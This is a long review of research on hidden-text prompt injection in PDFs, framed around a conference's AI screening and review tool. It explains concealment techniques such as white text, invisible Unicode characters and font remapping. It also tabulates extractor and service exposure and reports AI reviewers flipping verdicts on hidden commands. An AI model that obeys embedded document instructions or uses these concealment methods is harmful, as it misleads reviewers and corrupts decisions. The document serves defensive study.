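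Attackers have two main ways to write an invisible message. One uses Unicode's tag characters, a deprecated set that mirrors ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation. According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), virtually no font displays them, yet security researchers have reported since 2024 that several leading models read them as text and follow instructions written in them. The other uses zero-width characters, which take up no space. Two of these can stand for 0 and 1, so a sequence of eight can encode one letter.

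*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how often five models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed invisible instructions. The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5.2. Each prompt contained a visible trivia question and an invisible instruction to give a different answer. Without a hint about the hidden characters, models complied at most 1.1% of the time if they couldn't run code and 0 to 11% of the time if they could. Compliance reached 98 to 100% in the most susceptible cases, but only when the model could run code and had been told in the system prompt that certain characters encoded a hidden instruction.

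An author who submits an abstract can't access the system prompt, so the low figures are the ones that apply to the conference. They are reassuring for these five models and this kind of instruction, but they aren't zero, and a tool that runs code is at more risk than one that only reads.

Invisible characters look the same to the committee as white text, but software can find them much more easily. The white sentence in file B left the extracted string unchanged, while invisible characters change the string. A filter can therefore look for them directly, without comparing the text with the page. Graves warns that removing every zero-width character would damage some Indic scripts and compound emoji, and recommends filtering the patterns that spell hidden messages. Whether a character is invisible also depends on the program displaying it, so the string alone doesn't show exactly what a person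 saw.

### One sentence in four places

Suppose an author wants the conference's model to receive a particular sentence, such as a false result or a command to recommend acceptance. The table applies to tools that give the model extracted text. Its last row also requires that the extractor follow the font's table.

| Where the author puts it | What a committee member sees | What could catch a command | What could catch a false result |
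|---|---|---|---|
| Openly in the abstract | The sentence | Reading it, or a text classifier | Reading it against the full paper or outside evidence |
| Openly in the body of the PDF | The sentence, if she reads that far | Reading it, or a text classifier that may also flag honest quotations | Reading it against the paper's data or outside evidence |
| In white text | Blank space | A text classifier for the wording; a colour check or comparison with the page to show that it is hidden | A colour check or comparison with the page |
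| Through a font remapping | A different, harmless sentence | A text classifier for the wording; comparison with the page to show that it is hidden | Comparison with the page |

The model receives the same sentence in all four cases. A text classifier might detect the command wherever it is placed, so in this respect hidden text is like ordinary injection. The classifier is very unlikely to detect the false result. A careful reader might notice the false result in the first two rows, but not in the last two, where it isn't visible on the page.

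Only comparison with the page covers both hidden placements, and a small remapping can still defeat it because OCR sometimes drops or misreads a digit. If the conference tolerates single-character differences, it may miss a change from "31%" to "3%". If it doesn't, it will have to investigate honest papers whenever the OCR makes a mistake.

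## Tests of PDF software and AI services

Hidden text affects an AI system only if the software that reads the file passes the text on to it. Liu and Ming made the largest set of measurements. They tested their 25 gaps first on PDF programs, to see whether the programs extracted the false text, and then on commercial AI services, to see whether that text appeared in the answer a user receives.

### Sixteen PDF programs

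For the first test, Liu and Ming made 25 one-page PDFs. Each used one gap and contained a unique, meaningless marker. They counted a gap as exposed if the text a program extracted contained either the marker or the wrong letters or word order that the gap should produce.

Ten of the 16 programs both draw pages and extract text. They include the commercial readers Adobe Acrobat, Foxit and PDF Expert, as well as PDFium and PDF.js, which display PDFs in Chrome and Firefox. Liu and Ming compared the text each program extracted with the page it drew. They used OCR first, then looked at every drawing themselves. A hit means that the text a program extracted differed from the text it drew for the same file.

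All ten did this on some of the gaps. Acrobat exposed the fewest, at 9 of 25, followed by Ghostscript (11) and Xpdf (12). MuPDF and PDF Expert each exposed 19, and PDFium exposed 22.

Acrobat's score makes it look slightly better than it is, because several of the font-decoding files made its text export fail, and Liu and Ming recorded failures separately from exposed gaps. A conference whose extractor failed in this way would avoid a false result but wouldn't receive the paper's text.

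| What the file contains | Programs that exposed it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Text at near-zero size, fully transparent text, text squeezed to almost no width | 10 each |
| White text, covered text, unpainted text, text as a clipping path, zero-height text | 9 each |
| Text outside the clipping path | 8 |
| An altered /ToUnicode table | 7 |
| Text on a layer that is switched off | 6 |
| Replacement text in /ActualText, by span or by character | 5 each |
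| Text below the visible page | 3 |
| Reading-order splits | 3 to 6 |
| Font-decoding splits | 2 to 9 |

These programs more likely return hidden text because nobody had much reason to filter it than because visibility is hard to work out. All ten already draw pages, and all ten returned near-zero text, which is among the easiest kinds to filter out. Searchable scans depend on invisible text, and until recently the worst result of extracting too much was a messy copy-and-paste.

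The other six programs mainly supply text to other software: pypdf, PDFMiner, LlamaParse, OpenDataLoader, Docling and Unstructured. A developer building the conference's tool might choose one of them. Liu and Ming looked only at these programs' text output, so they counted a gap whenever a program returned the false text, without comparing it to how the program draws the page. pypdf exposed 20 gaps, LlamaParse exposed 10, and the rest fell in between. All six returned the false letters from an altered /ToUnicode table, and none used /ActualText. pypdf and PDFMiner returned every kind of hidden text in the catalogue.

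LlamaParse and OpenDataLoader, which were designed to prepare documents for language models, did better than the general-purpose libraries. OpenDataLoader, which exposed 11 gaps, also has built-in filters for some hidden text. But Liu and Ming caution that the newer tools sometimes lost the difficult text, so a low score doesn't mean the tool checked the text against the page.

An informal test reached a similar result for the most common tricks. OneOffTech's *Ultraviolet* (2026), a June post on the software company's blog, describes running one test PDF through 13 parser set-ups. Eleven included white, transparent, clipped and covered text in their output. PyMuPDF blocked only the clipped text, and LLMWhisperer, in the mode tested, blocked all four kinds. Docling returned tiny text with one of its two extraction engines but not the other, so knowing which tool was used isn't enough to predict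 the result. I wouldn't rely much on this test alone, since it's one file on a company blog, but it used a different file and several different tools.

### Seven commercial services

Liu and Ming's second test covered seven services that accepted PDFs through an official API in March 2026. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3, xAI's Grok 4.2 and three from Chinese companies: Kimi K2.6, Qwen-Long and GLM-5.1.

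The models performed two kinds of task. In the summary task, the page showed a short news story, such as one about a town library reopening after repairs, and the extracted text contained a claim that wasn't on the page. The models had to write a two- or three-sentence summary. In the question task, the page might show the review code "LARK-27" while the extracted text read "LARK-27XQ9", and the models had to give the exact answer from the document. Neither prompt mentioned hidden text, and the hidden text contained no commands.

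The summary task used 13 gaps and the question task used the other 12. Eleven of the 13 summary gaps also worked as questions, which brought the total to 36 cases. Liu and Ming sent each case to each service ten times, making 2,520 calls.

When the task was to answer a question, the attack counted as a success only if the model returned the false answer exactly. When the task was to write a summary, Liu and Ming searched each summary for words that appeared only in the extracted text, then read every apparent success. They rejected any in which the model merely warned that the file contained hidden text.

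They also ran each case five times per service with the gap removed and everything else unchanged. None of the 1,260 control runs produced the false claim or answer. A model was unlikely to guess "XQ9", so the control matters more for the summaries, where a keyword search might have matched an ordinary phrase by chance.

Gemini 3 exposed the fewest of the 25 gaps, at 12, and GPT-5.4 the most, at 21. Across all seven services, 113 of the 175 combinations of gap and service were exposed.

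The scoring rule counts a combination as exposed if the attack succeeds in even one of ten calls, but this low threshold made little difference. The attack succeeded at least eight times in ten for 65 of the 69 exposed combinations in the summary task and 96 of 100 in the question task. Requiring eight successes would remove at most 8 of the 113 combinations. Ten calls are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, since even ten successes out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of 72%.

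The totals make a poor safety ranking. An attacker needs only one gap, and Gemini 3's 12 gaps included ten of the 11 kinds of hidden text. Kimi K2.6 let through only seven kinds of hidden text but exposed all three semantic overrides. Several of the 25 gaps are close variants of one another, so one detail in how a service's extractor handles fonts can change its total by several points.

GPT-5.4's score also suggests that sending a page image along with the text may not protect the model. If OpenAI's API already sent both in March, as it does now, GPT-5.4 received a page image showing "LARK-27" and still gave the longer code from the text. That choice would be understandable, since extracted text is normally the better source for exact characters.

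Liu and Ming wrote all the documents for the test, and each was one page long. A false paragraph is a large part of a one-page news story, so a summary that omitted it would be odd. A summary of a 12-page paper might omit the same paragraph because there is more material to cover. The answer to a direct question about a changed figure should depend less on length, if the service processes long and short files the same way.

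### The same model by different routes

Liu and Ming then sent the same documents through cloud companies that resell access to some models, and through the web chat products that most vendors offer.

| Model | Official API | Web chat | Cloud reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 | 17 (Microsoft Azure) |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 | not tested |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 | not tested |
| Qwen | 17 | 13 | not tested |
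| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 | 15 (Amazon Bedrock) |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 | not tested |

The Qwen row compares two different models, because Qwen-Long is available only through the API and the web product used Qwen 3.5. Gemini's zero applies only to short files, since its web chat exposed 21 gaps with a 120-page document.

Neither web chat nor the API was consistently safer. Claude had 15 exposed gaps through the API and 19 in web chat, while GPT-5.4 had 21 through the API and 19 in web chat.

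On Azure, GPT-5.4 no longer exposed text below the page, text at near-zero size, text of zero height or one of the reading-order splits. False /ToUnicode and /ActualText entries still mostly worked. Azure's version seems to discard text with an implausible size or position, which would not stop false characters assigned to words of normal size and position.

Liu and Ming also compared versions from the same vendor. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ considerably in ability and price, yet each exposed the same 15 gaps. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 both exposed 21. GPT-5.5 exposed 18, because the three size and position tricks that failed through Azure also failed on it.

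These results support Liu and Ming's view that the software preparing the file matters more than the model. If success depended mainly on the model's judgement, a weaker and a stronger Claude should differ on at least a few gaps. Most individual results were also close to all or nothing, as expected if the false text either reached the model every time or never did.

The experiment wasn't well suited to finding differences between models, though. The false claims were harmless, nothing about "LARK-27XQ9" looks suspicious, and the question prompt told the model to use only the document. Any competent model would probably repeat what it received, so the finding is about exposure to false content. The choice of model could matter much more with a hidden command to accept a paper, which a model might refuse.

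Running a model on one's own computer doesn't avoid the problem. Liu and Ming tested Ollama and LM Studio, two programs that run models locally and can open PDFs. Ollama exposed 16 gaps and LM Studio 17. The /ActualText trick failed on both because they ignored it, and LM Studio timed out on three of the font files. These scores aren't strictly comparable with the others, because Liu and Ming inspected the text passed to the model and didn't require the model to repeat it. A conference that kept every submission on its own machines for confidentiality could still give its model words that nobody can see.

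### Identifying a hidden extractor

A conference that buys a screening tool usually can't find out which text extractor it uses. Liu and Ming found that extraction errors can help identify the extractor, because different programs make different mistakes with the same file.

One test used a four-page PDF with one gap on each page: an altered /ToUnicode table, a three-column layout stored in the wrong order, and two fonts with missing information. Each of the 16 programs produced a different set of four short strings, so the strings were enough to identify a program within this group.

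Liu and Ming then tried the method on LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications around language models. LangChain has several loaders that turn files into text, each using its own extraction software. The researchers looked for the smallest set of test files that would distinguish seven of the PDF loaders, and found that two files were enough.

The first file contains a visible "LARK-27" followed by an invisible, zero-height "XQ9". Several loaders return the whole string. The Docling loader moves "XQ9" to the front, Unstructured keeps only the "X", and OpenDataLoader removes the hidden part. The second file, the Type 3 font example, shows "ABC". PyPDF returns the names of the drawings, PyMuPDF returns "CAB", and others return the letters on the page.

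Liu and Ming report that the two files distinguish all 21 possible pairs of loaders, but their published outputs for PyPDFium2 and PDFMiner are identical on both files. The published outputs therefore distinguish only 20 pairs. Their simplified table may omit a difference between these two loaders, such as spacing.

Identifying the software behind a commercial service is less certain because the service may clean up the text, switch to OCR or update its software without notice. In one case, Kimi's web chat displayed a record of using PyPDF2 but gave an answer that didn't match PyPDF2's output. Adobe's desktop Acrobat and its online extraction service each exposed gaps that the other didn't. Liu and Ming therefore treat a match as evidence of how a service behaves, but don't claim to know the exact program or version behind it.

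Before buying a tool, a conference could upload a test PDF containing hidden text and ask the tool what the document says. The answer would show whether hidden text reaches the model, even if the vendor won't discuss its software. An attacker could run the same test on any product that lets users upload files and read the answers. This would be harder with a private screening tool that sends authors only a decision.

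### Document loaders for retrieval systems

Loaders also process the files that enter a shared search index. Answering questions from such an index is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested five popular loaders in *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, about a year before Liu and Ming's paper. They used 19 techniques on PDFs, Word files and web pages. Some techniques inject text that a reader can't see, which threatens the soundness of extraction. Others obfuscate visible text so that software no longer recognises it, which threatens the completeness of extraction.

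Pajola's *PhantomText Toolkit*, the code released with the study, can inject text that is transparent or close to zero in size. For obfuscation, it can insert zero-width characters into a word or replace letters with lookalikes from another alphabet. A reader would still recognise a medicine's name altered this way, but a search for the name could miss it. The public toolkit lists white text, off-page text and metadata as unfinished, so repeating tests of those would require other software.

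The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. This figure covers three file formats and both kinds of attack, so it isn't the success rate for hidden text in PDFs alone. No whole number of successes out of 357 gives 74.4%, which suggests the figure is an average of several rates.

A successful attack on a loader may not change the answer a user gets. Liu and Ming point out that the system may later split the hidden passage in two or never retrieve it. Castagnaro and colleagues tested this on six complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants, and reported high success rates there too. Those tests date from July 2025 or earlier, so they're weak evidence about either company's current products.

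### What has changed since the tests

Vendors have replaced many of the models in Liu and Ming's main test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer ones, including the GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 that Li tested with Office files. Grok 4.2, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 also have successors. A new model can use the old ingestion software, as the three Claude models did, so the 2026 scores may still apply to newer models. The scores may also go out of date if a vendor changes its extractor without renaming the model.

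A small test from November suggests that hidden PDF text still affects AI assistants. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes giving an algebra quiz to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asking for worked answers. One version of the PDF contained a sixth problem that wasn't visible on the page. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but still solved the extra problem.

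This test used one quiz and two assistants, too few to estimate a rate. It adds a case that Liu and Ming's tests didn't cover, in which the hidden text gave the assistants extra work instead of a false fact to repeat. It also shows that an assistant can notice a mismatch and still handle it badly. The author didn't need to fool either assistant about the file to get an extra answer from it.

Newer work has found that text extraction can also lose formatting such as strikethrough, which Liu and Ming's catalogue doesn't include. A PDF usually stores a strikethrough as a thin line drawn across the letters, not as part of the text. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026) reports a test on 126 pieces of formatted text, including struck-out and highlighted words. Plain text extraction found the words in 107 cases but recovered the formatting in none. The best tools recovered the formatting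 in 65. A model can therefore receive a crossed-out contract clause with no sign that it was crossed out. An author could use this against the conference without any hidden text, by printing a claim with a line through it.

There is little sign of a general fix. Liu and Ming reported their findings to all seven vendors before submitting the paper and say discussions are ongoing. GPT-5.5 improved on only three tricks, and they report nothing that links this improvement to their disclosure.

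Vendors may not all agree that they should fix this. *Poisoned Typeface*, by Paz, describes a related attack on web pages, which the security company LayerX tested in December 2025. A custom font made a page display dangerous instructions to the user while the underlying text was harmless fan fiction. All 11 assistants tested, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, told the user that the page was safe. When LayerX reported this, every affected vendor except Microsoft replied that it was out of scope because it involved social engineering, meaning that it worked by deceiving a person. That reply is harder to justify when a PDF misleads the model, since the person reading the page has made no mistake.

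## Experiments with hidden instructions, chiefly in AI peer review

Liu and Ming tested commercial services with false claims, which a model had little reason to doubt, but a model can refuse to follow a hidden command. Most controlled experiments on hidden commands in documents use peer review, where a sentence in white text could get an author a better score. Authors have hidden such sentences in real preprints, and conference organisers now hide their own to catch reviewers who hand the work to a chatbot. Organisers caught hundreds of reviewers this way at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026).

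### What one white sentence does to a review

In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) made four versions of a single urology paper, one with no deliberate flaws and three with errors planted in the methods, results or discussion. They hid a sentence in white text that praised the paper and recommended acceptance. Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini reviewed the versions with and without it, 30 times per condition. The hidden sentence raised the acceptance rate from 0% to nearly 100% for all three models.

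The hidden sentence also made the criticisms in the reviews less complete. The share of reviews that listed every planted error in the methods section fell from 56% to 26%, so an editor who ignored the recommendation and read only the criticisms would still have missed problems.

The jump in acceptance rate from 0% to 100% makes the change look larger than it was for some models. Without the attack, Claude 3 Haiku gave the paper an average score of 4 out of 5 but accepted none of the versions, presumably because it could ask for revisions instead. The hidden sentence raised its average to 4.99 and Gemini's from 2.5 to 5.

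In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) used 26 papers that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had rejected. They added white text in a tiny font at the top of the page with the PhantomText toolkit. They uploaded each PDF to a chat service by hand and asked for a review, as a busy reviewer might. Four researchers wrote the requests.

They tried three kinds of attack. Some hidden text instructed the model to write a favourable review. Some was meant to stop the model from writing a review, by making the user appear to be in a personal crisis so that the model would offer help instead. The rest was meant to leave a mark that would later prove a chatbot had processed the paper, such as Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, or a mention of an irrelevant theorem. An honest author might want to block or expose a chatbot review, so not every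 hidden instruction is an attempt to cheat.

| Result | GPT-4o, 26 papers | o3, 2 papers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, no hidden text | 7.93 | 6.40 | 7.23 |
| Average score, hidden request for top scores | 9.79 | 9.39 | 7.78 |
| Average score, hidden role-play request | 9.01 | 8.22 | 8.19 |
| Cyrillic letters in the review | 78% | 100% | 63% |
| Irrelevant theorem in the review | 35% | 99% | 49% |
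| No usable review | 100% | 100% | 35% |

Only GPT-4o reviewed all 26 papers, so the other columns are much weaker evidence. Collu and colleagues tested a fourth model, Claude Sonnet 4, only on the attack that blocks a review, because its free version allowed very few PDF uploads. After dozens of failed attempts, they found a form of the attack that worked in all 40 trials.

The attacks worked partly because they imitated a user's message. Collu and colleagues put copies of the tags that mark a user's words before their hidden text. When they removed the tags, the success rate of the Cyrillic attack on GPT-4o fell from 90% to zero on one paper and from 95% to 5% on another. This drop is consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that models can treat a document's text as the user's. The blocking attack still worked 93% and 80% of the time without the tags.

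Collu and colleagues also tested five hidden prompts from real preprints. None measurably changed GPT-4o's scores on two rejected papers. The researchers suggest that the prompts failed because they conflicted with the reviewer's request and lacked the tags. But GPT-4o had given both papers about 8 out of 10 without hidden text, so the scores had little room to rise.

### A reviewer that already says yes

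Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that most of the models he tested rated papers generously. He asked ten models to review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, after telling them that the conference accepts fewer than a quarter of submissions. Each model reviewed the papers with no added text, with a short note asking for high scores, and with a short note asking for low ones. Human reviewers had given positive ratings, meaning borderline accept or better, 43% of the time.

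| Model | Positive ratings, no note | Note asking for high scores | Note asking for low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94% | 99% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |

Keuper writes in his abstract that "many models" accept more than 95% of papers without an attack. In his results, only two of the ten models exceed 95%, although two more reach 94%.

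The three models missing from the table, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, gave positive ratings to between 6% and 14% of papers, and neither note changed their ratings much. Between 56% and 70% of their ratings were numbers that aren't on ICLR's scale, which suggests that they were bad at following detailed instructions in general and probably weren't resisting the attack.

When an AI review tool already recommends accepting most papers, the effect of hidden requests for acceptance is hard to measure. Suppose a conference's tool recommends accepting 95 of 100 papers that contain no hidden text. If every author then adds a hidden request and every request works, the tool recommends all 100, and the acceptance rate rises by only five percentage points. If the attack reversed half of the tool's rejections, the rate would rise by 2.5 points.

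Let *b* be the share of clean papers the tool accepts, and *s* the share of its rejections that the attack reverses. If the attack never turns an acceptance into a rejection, then:

rise in acceptance rate = (1 − *b*) × *s*

If an AI reviewer accepts 95% of papers without hidden instructions, an attack can raise the acceptance rate by at most 5 percentage points. If it accepted 43%, the human rate in Keuper's data, a perfect attack would raise the rate by 57 points.

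A rise of five points is also hard to distinguish from chance, because a model's verdict on the same paper can vary between runs. If five papers out of 100 moved from reject to accept and none moved the other way, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. A published study could therefore report no significant effect from an attack that worked every time.

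Mistral Medium is close to this case. The note with instructions to give high scores raised its positive ratings by one point, while the note with instructions to give low scores removed all of them. Anyone who ran only the first test would conclude that such notes hardly affect this model.

The formula also helps separate models that look similar. GPT-5-nano gained five of the six points available, so *s* was about 83%. Ministral 8B gained one of 11, or about 9%. The request for high scores therefore had little effect on Ministral, even though the request for low scores cut its positive ratings by more than half.

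### Always asking for the opposite

Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, had each model give its verdict on a manuscript, then hid a request for the opposite verdict in the manuscript. The 180 manuscripts, half preprints and half published articles, covered cardiology and critical care. They uploaded these as Word files to four chat services, with the hidden request in white text between the abstract and the introduction. They then repeated the test with a warning in the reviewer's request, telling the model to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript and to report it.

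| Model | Accepted at first | Reversed by hidden text | Reversed despite a warning | Reported the hidden text when warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.3% | 100% | 99.4% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.7% | 97.8% | 85.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4 | 85.0% | 82.8% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.2% | 57.2% | 38.9% | 98.8% |

Overall, hidden text reversed 84.4% of 720 recommendations. DeepSeek-V3 initially accepted 177 of the 180 manuscripts, so a test that only requested acceptance could have changed at most three recommendations, raising the acceptance rate by 1.7 percentage points. The hidden text reversed all three rejections, but three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate below 50%. The requests for rejection provided much stronger evidence because all 177 succeeded.

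Tomazini and colleagues ran each condition only once per model and manuscript, so if a model's verdict changed by chance, they counted that as a success for the hidden text. A second run without the hidden text would have shown how often this happens. Chance is very unlikely to explain DeepSeek's result, but it could account for some of the reversals in the other models.

### Requests for rejection in four languages

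Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025), in *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, took 484 papers accepted by ICML and added an instruction, in white text at the bottom of the first page, to reject the paper and give it a low score. They wrote the instruction in English and machine-translated it into Japanese, Chinese and Arabic. Llama 3, running on a laptop, reviewed the clean version of each paper and the four altered versions, one in each language, using the first 6,000 characters of extracted text.

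On a ten-point scale, the English text lowered the average score by 6.16, the Japanese by 5.20 and the Chinese by 4.20. The Arabic text lowered it by 0.05, which was not statistically significant.

The English instruction moved 52.5% of all 484 papers from acceptance to a worse verdict. The 484 include papers that Llama 3 hadn't accepted in the first place, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly half of the accepted papers kept their acceptance. Since 99.2% of all decisions became harsher, almost every paper the model had accepted probably lost its acceptance.

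Theocharopoulos and colleagues suggest that the Arabic text failed because developers train models to follow instructions mostly in English. Extraction from the PDF could also have garbled the text, since Arabic runs from right to left, and they don't report checking for this. Position can't explain the failure, because the English text worked from the same place on the page.

The Arabic version still changed 37% of decisions, about half for the worse and half for the better. The model ran at a setting that removes randomness, so the altered text caused these changes, not ordinary variation between runs. An instruction can therefore affect a review without pushing it in the direction the attacker wanted.

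The finding covers only one small, older model and one machine-translated sentence, so it does not establish that hidden instructions in Arabic are harmless. Newer models may follow them much better.

### Why GPT-5-mini both gave way and held firm

In Keuper's test, a two-sentence note raised GPT-5-mini's positive ratings from 54% to 100%. Three months later, *When Reject Turns into Accept* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that none of its 15 attacks changed the same model's acceptance rate.

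Sahoo and colleagues tested hidden instructions on 13 models. Some of their attacks disguised the instruction with symbols or misspellings, some presented the review as a different task, such as testing software, and some invented support from experts. They put the instruction in white one-point type in the bottom corner of the last page, then compared each model's scores for the altered and clean versions of the paper. The eight open models, which they ran on their own machines, reviewed 200 documents, and the five commercial models reviewed 50.

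The attacks greatly increased acceptance by several open models. The largest rise was 86.26%, for Mistral Small. The paper calls this a percentage increase, but the figure is almost certainly in percentage points, because Claude Haiku 4.5's only changes were rises of exactly 2.00, or one paper in 50. The rise for Gemma 3 was more than 80 points under two of the attacks, while the change for Qwen3, a model of similar size, was close to zero under most of them.

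A higher score does not always show that the model followed the hidden instruction. Tulu 3's scores rose by about 7.2 points out of 35 under many quite different attacks, so it may have reacted to the extra text without distinguishing between them. Attacks that invented support from other people sometimes lowered scores, by about four points for Falcon 3.

The commercial models were much steadier. No attack changed the acceptance rate of GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted at most one extra paper and Gemini 2.5 Flash at most two. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest of the five, and its acceptance rate rose by up to 13 points.

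These low figures are unlikely to be due to scores having little room to rise, unless the models were extremely lenient. ICLR had rejected 25 of the 50 documents, and another 15 were conference templates with no scientific content. But the study by Sahoo and colleagues differed from Keuper's in several other ways that could have affected the results.

The experiments differ in where they place the hidden instructions. Keuper put his note before the paper, whereas Sahoo and colleagues put theirs at the end. Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026), in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, found that hidden instructions near the start of a document consistently had more influence. They ran 5,600 trials with ChatGPT and Gemini on manuscripts from two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, all published before November 2022. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions 78% of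 the time and Gemini 86%. These figures measure how often the models followed the instructions, so they aren't comparable with Keuper's acceptance rates.

Repeating the hidden text can partly make up for a poor position or a weak request. In Collu and colleagues' tests on one paper, GPT-4o mentioned the irrelevant theorem in 5% of its reviews when the hidden text was only on the front page, and in 80% when it was on every page.

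The hidden text also differed in style. Keuper's note was a plain request of the kind a reviewer might type, while Sahoo and colleagues adapted known tricks for defeating a model's safety training. Models trained to resist those tricks may be more open to a polite request. Neither experiment tested this, but it would explain why Keuper's simpler attack worked better on GPT-5-mini.

The wording of the reviewer's own request also affects whether a hidden instruction works. In Collu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o mentioned the theorem in 17% of reviews with one researcher's wording and in 65% with another's. The wording that gave 65% was the shortest of the four, but it also gave the lowest success rate for the Cyrillic attack, 58%, compared with 93% for the most susceptible wording. A conference therefore can't assume that a longer request is safer, or that a request that protects against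 one instruction will protect against another.

### Uploaded files and pasted text

Only some of these experiments tested the whole attack, from a file with hidden text to a finished review. Keuper converted the PDFs to text and then put his instruction in front of the result. In a separate check, he confirmed that his conversion tool could extract white text from a PDF. His main experiment therefore measures how models respond to an instruction at the start of the text, not how often an author's white text would reach the model.

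In their main text, Sahoo and colleagues say that they hid the instruction in the PDF and then converted the file, but the caption of their workflow diagram puts the conversion first. If the caption is right, they did not test whether their instruction, set in white one-point type, would survive text extraction.

Theocharopoulos and colleagues did extract their text from altered PDFs, but a tool that reads only the first 6,000 characters would miss an instruction on page 8. On the other hand, the instruction made up a larger share of the model's input than it would in a full paper.

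Collu and colleagues' manual uploads most closely resemble what a careless reviewer does, but failed attacks are harder to interpret because the service may not have passed the hidden text to the model. Keuper found that Gemini's web chat didn't pick up white text, whereas in Collu and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded that it could see a word from their white text.

### Warnings and stricter requests

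A conference could tell its model to be critical, or warn it about hidden instructions. When Choi and colleagues asked for stricter reviews, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash still accepted every manuscript that contained the hidden sentence. GPT-4o mini's acceptance rate stayed near zero, but the hidden sentence still affected its reviews. It recommended minor revision for all of the manuscripts and gave them higher scores than before.

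Tomazini and colleagues' explicit warning reduced reversals from 84.4% to 76.8%, and they conclude that it made no meaningful difference. But the warning had a larger effect on hidden requests for acceptance, which are the main concern for a conference. Across the four models, these requests succeeded in 58 of 77 cases (75%) without the warning and 31 of 77 (40%) with it. The success rate of requests for rejection fell only from 86% to 81%. Those requests dominate the overall figure because the models had accepted most manuscripts to begin with.

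The difference was widest for Claude Opus 4. With the warning, hidden text made it accept 3 of the 32 manuscripts it had rejected, but reject 67 of the 148 it had accepted. It also reported the hidden text in nearly every manuscript, so it may sometimes have rejected a paper because it had found an attempt at manipulation. The study would still count such a rejection as a success for the attacker. Even without a warning, Claude refused to review 19 manuscripts, citing ethical violations.

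That explanation doesn't fit DeepSeek-V3 as well. It reported hidden text in 61% of the manuscripts when warned, yet it also accepted two of the three papers it had first rejected, in line with the hidden instructions. Three papers are too few to give a rate, but they show that a model can report hidden text often and still follow it in a particular case. A 40% attack success rate is also far too high for a tool that helps decide which papers get published.

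### A quiz with an invisible question

Howard's algebra quiz instead tested a hidden request that looked like part of the user's task. Besides the invisible sixth problem, the altered PDF's text layer contained two visible questions in reverse order and several requests unrelated to algebra. These requests asked an AI solver to identify its provider and version, referred to a cryptographic signature, and borrowed a phrase from *The Shining*.

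Claude and Codex both solved the hidden problem in the altered file, but neither visibly complied with the unrelated requests. Codex wrote that it was treating embedded notes to AI systems as content, not instructions, and then worked through the extra problem. Each was also given an unaltered copy in a fresh session, with the same neutral request for a complete answer sheet, and neither added a sixth answer.

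Howard argues that the user had asked for answers to the quiz, which had five problems on the page. But it isn't obvious that the assistants did anything wrong. Claude explained that the sixth problem wasn't on the printed page and that it had included the answer for completeness. That note would have helped a teacher who had lost a question through a formatting mistake.

The result still matters for the conference, because a hidden request may be more likely to succeed when it fits the document around it. Collu and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o mentioned the irrelevant theorem in 80% of its reviews of a theoretical paper, but in only 3% of its reviews of a paper with no theory. An author could hide an extra reviewing criterion that favours the paper, and a model that ignores crude commands might apply it as part of the review.

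### How far newer models resist

GPT-5 held steady in Sahoo and colleagues' test, which is the best sign of progress in these peer-review experiments. However, Collu and colleagues report that their attack for blocking a review still worked on GPT-5, so the first result doesn't prove general resistance.

All the models named in the peer-review experiments were released in 2025 or earlier, even those in the 2026 papers by Choi and colleagues (January) and Tomazini and colleagues (June). The results are therefore a poor guide to how often the conference's tool would fail today.

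Most tests of newer models do not hide instructions in a PDF. Ye and colleagues put fake user commands on a web page, where they rarely succeeded, and Graves put invisible characters directly into the prompt. Neither test shows what a model does when a PDF's page image and extracted text disagree. Li hid text in files, but the text contained no commands. Howard's quiz tested two 2026 assistants with hidden requests in a PDF, but it gives only one attacked run for each assistant, and Howard didn't control how they processed the PDF.

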